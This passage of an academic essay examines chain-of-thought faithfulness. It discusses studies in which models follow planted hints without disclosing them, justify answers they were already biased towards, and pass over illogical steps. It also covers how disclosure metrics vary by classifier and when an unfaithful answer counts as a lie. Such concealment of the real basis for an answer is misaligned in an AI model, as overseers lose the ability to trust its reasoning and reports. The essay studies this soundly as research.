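It is less certain that the leaning causes the answers. The wording of a question might affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then decide the answer, in which case the chain would state what decided it. Arcuschin and colleagues think it more likely that the models justify an answer they are already biased towards, though they describe their evidence as preliminary. Some models kept the same facts in their answers to one question of a pair and altered them for the other, and probes could partly detect the bias before the reasoning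 began.

A leaning towards "no" influences the answer but is not a reason for it, so we would hardly expect it to appear as a step in an argument. The chain is still misleading, because it presents geography as having settled the question.

The same researchers found a related failure in hard mathematics problems. Models sometimes reached a correct answer through a plainly illogical step without acknowledging it, but classified the step as illogical when asked about it separately. Such a chain doesn't justify the answer or explain where it came from.

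### What counts as acknowledging a hint

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in *Lie to Me*. The hints in *Lie to Me* were more explicit, and the model may have changed in the meantime, but much of the difference could come from how the researchers classified the chains. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases:

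- **Patterns:** a program searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested".
- **Patterns and panel:** any match counts as an acknowledgment, and three language models vote on the remaining chains.
- **Sonnet judge:** Claude Sonnet 4 decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

| Model | Patterns | Patterns and panel | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
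| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve with the panel and seventh with the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third.

The panel method and the Sonnet judge disagreed most on the professor hint. In 883 of 2,034 cases, only the panel method counted the chain as acknowledging the hint, and in two cases only the Sonnet judge did. A chain can mention the hint without presenting it as a reason for the answer. For example, it may include the professor's opinion and a statement that the answer will be worked out independently, then end with the professor's option.

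Disclosure requires more than mentioning the hint, so the Sonnet judge's criterion is closer to the right one. But a judgment based only on the text can establish at most whether the chain presents the hint as a reason. Young did not check any of the classifiers against human labels and does not claim that any of them is correct. A disclosure rate therefore means little unless we know which classifier produced it, and comparisons between studies that used different classifiers are unreliable.

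### Incomplete or unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises a different objection, that an incomplete account can still be accurate. A chain must leave things out because it is a short text about a very large computation. The paper first reproduces the usual result. In three small models, at least 80% of the chains that followed a hint did not mention it. When the researchers replaced such chains with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. Those answers depended on the chains even though the chains did not mention the hint, as in the example of the colleague and the bus.

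A further analysis found that part of a hint's effect on the answer can come through a chain that doesn't mention the hint. The hint changes what the model writes, and that text then changes the answer. So a chain that omits the hint may still affect the answer, and it would be wrong to dismiss it as a rationalisation added afterwards.

The paper also asks whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4b, though below 50% for the other two models. For hints in metadata or in visual marks, extra attempts made little difference. The researchers take the rise for the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness. However, a steep rise is what one would expect from repetition alone. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16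 does so is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

The result shows that the model can mention the professor, but it does not help a reader who has only one chain, and the derivation reading is about that one chain. Omitting something is a milder fault than misreporting it, but a chain that omits what decided the answer also fails to disclose it.

### Whether the metrics track faithfulness

Studies use "faithfulness" for several of these properties. For example, *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) counts a chain as faithful if the model gives a different answer without it, which tests newness. Researchers can check such metrics by applying them to explanations whose faithfulness is already known.

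Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, constructed cases of this kind. They altered what a model takes to be true, so that one version has Berlin as the capital of France and another has London. Both versions should say "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. An explanation that cites Berlin is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second, and a good metric should score the matching explanation higher. They tested seven metrics, including the four ways of changing a chain that Lanham and colleagues introduced, and all seven often did no better than chance. The test is somewhat artificial, because in the main experiments they made the alterations through the prompt and supplied the explanations themselves. A metric might do better on explanations the model wrote itself.

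Angdembay and colleagues used human judgments instead. Annotators had labelled about 1,300 chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a faithful chain above an unfaithful one, so that 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Average change in the answer's probability when one step is removed | 0.35 |
| Treating every chain with a wrong answer as unfaithful | 0.70 |
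| A language model that reads the chain | 0.78 |

The scores for the first two methods come from a subset of 633 chains. The step-removal metric tended to rate unfaithful chains as more faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work around a missing step, so its answer barely changes, whereas a justification built around a fixed answer may no longer lead to that answer if a step is removed. The language model scored 0.83 on chains with correct answers but only 0.68 on chains with wrong answers, which made up 69% of the unfaithful chains.

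Human labels are not a perfect standard either. Annotators read the same text as everyone else, and Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators could plausibly see whether the answer was right. Step removal measures how much an answer depends on individual steps, so it may not agree with a reader's impression of honesty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that the existing metrics capture different aspects of faithfulness and are not interchangeable.

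### METR's reply

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied to the hint experiments in 2025. It argued, according to Young's summary in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, that a chain can be informative even when it is unfaithful. A reader may learn a great deal about what a model is doing from a chain that does not list every influence.

This argument is most convincing for cues that take several steps to use. Suppose the metadata contained a long calculation whose result identified an option, instead of naming the option. A model that could not do the calculation in one forward pass would have to write down intermediate results, and a reader could recognise them even if the model never attributed them to a hint. The text hints in *Lie to Me* all name the option outright, so a model can use them without writing anything, and the argument gives no reason to expect its chain to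 reveal them.

Even for complex cues, the protection depends on the model writing its intermediate results in words a reader can follow. A low rate of concealed cue-following would also be ambiguous, since a model may fail to follow a complex cue because it cannot interpret it.

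## Whether unfaithful reasoning defeats the reading

Many chains of thought have no effect on the answer, or leave out something that helped to decide it. A critic of the derivation reading can argue from this as follows:

1. If a chain is the derivation by which a model came to believe its answer, then the chain explains why the model believes it.
2. An unfaithful chain does not explain why the model gives its answer.
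3. So an unfaithful chain is not the derivation by which the model came to believe its answer.

Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), make the strongest published case for the second premise. Their subject is explanation, not belief. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought use them in a new system or data set and claim that this makes it interpretable. They consider the claim unjustified, because they call a chain faithful only if it meets three requirements:

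- **Soundness:** the steps follow the correct standards of reasoning.
- **Causal relevance:** replacing a statement in the chain with its negation would change the answer.
- **Completeness:** the chain discloses all the relevant causes of the conclusion.

These roughly match support, dependence and disclosure. Newness has no counterpart on the list.

Barez and colleagues also give a reason to expect unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints. A transformer computes many things in parallel, but a text is a single sequence, so a chain can describe at most one of the routes to an answer. They cite research that traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When that model adds 36 and 59, it partly relies on something like a look-up table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the result, it describes adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

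The addition example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model gave that description after the answer, while a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it. Parallel computation inside a forward pass doesn't rule out inference either, since a passenger's brain also works in parallel and the passenger can still infer r from q. For the derivation reading, it matters whether q, once written, affects what the model writes next. Barez and colleagues accept that it can. They distinguish a causal chain, whose steps affect the answer, from a faithful one, which must also state everything relevant. They also discuss the view that on hard tasks the chain is part of the computation. On that view, faithfulness would have to be judged task by task.

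The critic's argument works only if "explains" means the same thing in both premises. If a chain explains an answer by contributing to it, the second premise is false of chains that fail only disclosure. If explaining an answer requires a complete account of it, the first premise is false. For example, the passenger's derivation of r does not mention the friend's question, without which the passenger would never have drawn the inference. The argument therefore succeeds only against chains that fail dependence.

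### Four unfaithful chains

By the standard adopted earlier, a model explicitly believes a sentence if it would affirm it at once and can use it in what it writes next. Suppose first that the model has all three of the passenger's premises and writes:

> Today is a public holiday, so the buses run on the Sunday timetable. The last bus on that timetable leaves at nine. Yes.

The model would have answered "yes" without the chain, and would still answer "yes" if someone changed "nine" to "ten" in it. Newness and dependence therefore fail, but support holds. Disclosure holds if the model took the same two steps inside a forward pass, and fails if it remembered the time of the bus. If the model could also use r, for example to advise leaving the restaurant at half past eight, then it explicitly believed r before it wrote anything.

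A model can also produce an answer without drawing on any belief. Barez and colleagues imagine a model that answers "yes" to any question about prime numbers. Similarly, if a model answers "yes" to any question about buses, its "yes" when asked whether the last one leaves at ten is no evidence that it believes r.

In the earlier example of the colleague's remark, the chain leaves out a deciding premise. The model takes the time of the bus from the remark and writes:

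> The buses run on the Sunday timetable, and the last Sunday bus leaves at nine. Yes.

Disclosure fails, but the other three conditions can hold. The step to "nine" has support if the remark makes that time likely. The model now explicitly believes q, q → r and r, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model already knew the timetable.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* describes a way to measure how much of such an influence passes through the text. Let h be the remark, C the chain the model writes without it, and Cₕ the chain it writes with it. Then, averaged over many questions,

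direct effect = P(a | Γ and h, C) − P(a | Γ, C)

indirect effect = P(a | Γ, Cₕ) − P(a | Γ, C)

The indirect effect is the effect of the altered chain of thought when the remark is absent from the prompt. The three small models showed an indirect effect of the professor hint in every data set. The direct effect was generally larger for hints in metadata, which state the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger for visual marks.

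A model can also make a mistake and carry on as if it had not. With all three premises in the prompt, it writes:

> Today is a public holiday, so the buses run on the weekday timetable. The last bus on the Sunday timetable leaves at nine, so the last bus leaves at nine. Yes.

Barez and colleagues describe a similar chain about a triangle, in which the model calculates the longest side as 16 and later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" without comment. In the bus example, support fails at "weekday" and at the conclusion. The answer does not depend on the mistaken sentence, though it may depend on the rest of the chain. Disclosure fails because the model never states the correction. The model believes r, and it may explicitly believe q, which it never wrote. If it would affirm that the buses are on the Sunday timetable, and relied on this to reach nine o'clock, then "weekday" was a slip. Counting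 written sentences as beliefs would give the opposite result.

Finally, the chain and the answer may disagree:

> Today is a public holiday, so the buses run on the Sunday timetable. The last bus on that timetable leaves at nine. No.

Support fails at the last step, and disclosure fails because whatever led to "no" is missing from the chain. Dependence fails if the model still says "no" after "nine" is changed to "ten", since it was then ignoring the chain. If the model switches to "yes", dependence holds, but the model was using the chain to give the opposite of what it had worked out.

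The chain and the answer don't establish what this model believes. To find out, one would have to ask about the last bus in several other ways and set a task that requires the time. If the model consistently affirms r and uses it, it believes r even though it said "no". If it consistently denies r and plans around a different time, it believes ¬r. If the result changes with the wording, it has no settled belief about r.

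### Replies to the objection

A defender of the reading can reply that the logics require a transition from one belief state to another, but not a truthful report of that transition. In SL₇ the inference function produces the next set of beliefs, and the system does not describe how. In Solaki's logic, ⟨ρ⟩Bφ is true if applying the rule ρ leads to the belief that φ, whatever the agent says about it.

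This is a good answer to failures of disclosure. It does not help when dependence fails, because the derivation reading identifies the inference actions with the written steps. If the model reached r inside a forward pass and the text had no effect, the model made a transition, but the written steps were not that transition, and the number of tokens in the chain does not measure the resources the inference used.

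Another reply is that people leave out premises all the time. "Today is a public holiday, so the last bus leaves at nine" expresses an inference, though the speaker does not mention the timetable. Barez and colleagues would not object to every such gap, since they do not require a chain to match the internal computation one to one. The reply works if the model holds the missing premise, which one can check by asking it, and if adding the premise leaves the rest of the argument unchanged.

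The colleague's remark does not fit this pattern, because adding it replaces one argument with a weaker one that rests on someone's opinion. Other influences, such as a general tendency to answer "no", are not premises, so adding them would not complete the argument.

The third reply compares models with people, who also misreport why they think what they think. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected the classic evidence, including an experiment by Norman Maier. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned Maier's hint. Some had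 earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of these people said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

These people clearly believed a pendulum would work. Similarly, in a study of high school students who favoured busing pupils to integrate schools, most came to oppose it after a discussion with a persuasive opponent, and on average they remembered having opposed it all along. They held the new opinion even though their account of its history was false.

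But the comparison only supports the claim that an unfaithful reasoner has beliefs. Accepting it also means accepting the critic's conclusion, since nobody thinks those people solved the problem by the reasoning in their story about the twirling weight. There was also evidence for their belief apart from their explanation, because they tied a weight to the cord. When a model only answers questions, researchers have to run further tests to get such evidence.

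The comparison may also be unfair to chains of thought, because Maier's participants explained themselves afterwards, when people are more likely to forget or invent things than when they think aloud. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection on related grounds, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself, and introspection with reasoning or retrospection. By analogy, a chain could state the model's reasoning correctly and still omit the hint that prompted it. This would excuse some failures of disclosure but not failures of dependence, which researchers detect by altering the reasoning steps.

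Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know many contents of their minds, including intermediate results. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, reported an image of monkeys swinging from trees. They write that the image may have come before the solution and even helped, but that it was not the process that solved the problem. Similarly, q in a chain can be a real intermediate result even though the text does not show how the model got from q to r. The derivation reading requires the intermediate results to be real and to have an effect, but it does not require the chain to describe the computation between them.

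### A history and a justification

A chain can serve as a history of how the model came to believe r, or as a justification of r that anyone can check. A good history needs newness, dependence and disclosure, while a good justification needs support and true premises. When the answer is fixed in advance, the chain is a false history but still fully justifies r, because r follows from the passenger's premises whatever happened inside the model.

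Barez and colleagues consider a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation can help a doctor verify the diagnosis, although the model did not reach the diagnosis that way. Barez and colleagues worry that doctors will trust such explanations too much and that real biases will stay hidden. Both worries are reasonable, but they concern what the explanation shows about the model, not whether the textbook argument is correct.

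Unfaithfulness can still damage a justification, for example when the reader cannot check a premise. In the colleague example, a reader with a timetable can look up the last bus, so it doesn't matter where the model got "nine". A reader without a timetable has to trust the model, and would want to know that the time came from a colleague's opinion.

The other problem arises when the argument only makes its conclusion likely. If r follows deductively from true premises, nothing the chain leaves out can make r false. But suppose the chain relies on the rule that buses usually run on the Sunday timetable on public holidays, and omits a notice in the prompt that today is an exception. Every written step is reasonable, but the justification is still bad. A model that writes a chain to justify an answer it has already reached may leave out this kind of evidence.

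For some purposes, a justification also needs someone who is committed to it. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that giving a reason means taking on commitments and withdrawing them when they fail. Brandom separates the commitments a speaker acknowledges from those that follow from what the speaker has said, much as logicians separate explicit from implicit belief.

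Muhammad asked a Claude Sonnet model whether governments should ban AI companions. Its answer favored regulation, partly because they comfort lonely people. When told to suppose that long-term studies had found harm to mental health, the model agreed that this would undermine its earlier claim and said that severe enough harm might justify a ban. It never withdrew the claim in its own voice. Muhammad concludes that such explanations are tools in people's reasoning and not yet clear moves by a participant.

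One conversation is weak evidence, and a conditional answer to a hypothetical finding seems reasonable. But the distinction is useful when an institution bases a decision on a model's argument. Its staff, who remain responsible for the decision, can check the argument's steps without knowing how the model produced them.

### When an unfaithful answer is a lie

If a model's chain contains r and its answer denies r, it is tempting to call the answer a lie. van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, gives definitions in doxastic logic, the logic of belief. Someone who asserts φ is

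- truthful if Bφ;
- lying if B¬φ;
- bluffing if neither is true.

A truthful statement can be false, because the speaker may be mistaken. A lie normally also involves an intention to make the hearer believe φ, but van Ditmarsch leaves intentions out of the logic.

The speakers in this logic are perfect reasoners who always know whether they are lying, which van Ditmarsch calls a limitation. Whether a limited reasoner is lying depends on what B stands for. Suppose a model accepts the passenger's three premises and answers "no", which amounts to asserting ¬r.

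| What the model has worked out | Verdict if B is implicit belief | Verdict if B is explicit belief | What the chain alone suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about r | Lying | Bluffing | A guess, if the chain doesn't mention r |
| r | Lying | Lying | A lie, if the chain contains r |
| ¬r, by mistake | Lying and truthful at once | Truthful but wrong | An honest error, if the chain contains the mistake |

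Defining lying by implicit belief gives absurd verdicts. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic and gives a wrong answer to a sum would be lying. In the last row, the premises imply r but the model's beliefs also include ¬r, so the definition counts the answer as both a lie and the truth. The three categories exclude one another only if the speaker's beliefs are consistent. In *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, an agent's implicit beliefs also depend on the common ground it shares with others, so adding a fact to the common ground could turn an honest statement into a lie even if the speaker has thought nothing new.

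If lying is defined in terms of explicit belief, a model can lie about r only if it has worked r out. If newness holds, a model that answers "no" when asked about r is bluffing if it answers before the chain, and lying if it gives the same answer after inferring r.

The chain alone supports only a tentative judgment about whether a model lied. A model that writes r and then answers "no" may be lying, but it may also have ignored its chain and believe ¬r, or the "no" may result from random sampling. A chain without r doesn't rule out a lie either, since the model could have inferred r in a forward pass. Showing that the model lied would require evidence that it would affirm r in other contexts and could use r when it answered "no". The ordinary definition of lying would also require evidence that it intended to deceive.

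Intention also matters for the chain with the slip. The model wrote "weekday timetable" while believing q, so that sentence is a lie under the logical definition if it counts as an assertion. But it was only a mistake, and it is unclear whether a model asserts anything to anyone when it writes a step in a chain.

Failing to disclose an influence is also different from lying about the answer. The model that relied on the colleague believed r when it said "yes", so its answer was truthful. It lied about its reasons only if it claimed to have known the time already and explicitly believed it had got the time from the colleague. Maier's participants had no such belief about the swinging cord, and a model may have none about a hint. Low disclosure rates alone are therefore not evidence of lying.

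In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used Moore's paradox to test whether models understand the link between assertion and belief. Someone who lies or bluffs asserts something without believing it, so adding "but I don't believe that" would give them away. The study asked 12 models whether it makes sense for a speaker to say things like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". The models mostly ranked such sentences between coherent ones and contradictions, as people do. When the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding a comment, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning turned on, compared with 6 points for a coherent sentence. Most of the models thus distinguish asserting a sentence from reciting it, which any definition of lying must also do.

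The models also tended to predict that Robin would assert what she believes, even against her evidence. When inspections showed that a glass skywalk was safe but Robin felt that it wasn't, the models predicted that she would say it was not safe. Most ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when asked which situations could lead Robin to say that sentence, many of the same models included this one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models do not judge such sentences by working out what a speaker in Robin's position would say.

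The chains suggest that the models recall a rule instead. Without any context, 70% of the chains rejected the sentence by naming the paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. This evidence is weaker than the mismatch in the answers, and Zheng and colleagues treat the chains as behaviour, not as proof of what produced the judgment. The rule justifies rejecting the sentence whether or not the model used it. The experiments also concern what Robin may say, so they do not show whether the models themselves assert only what they believe.
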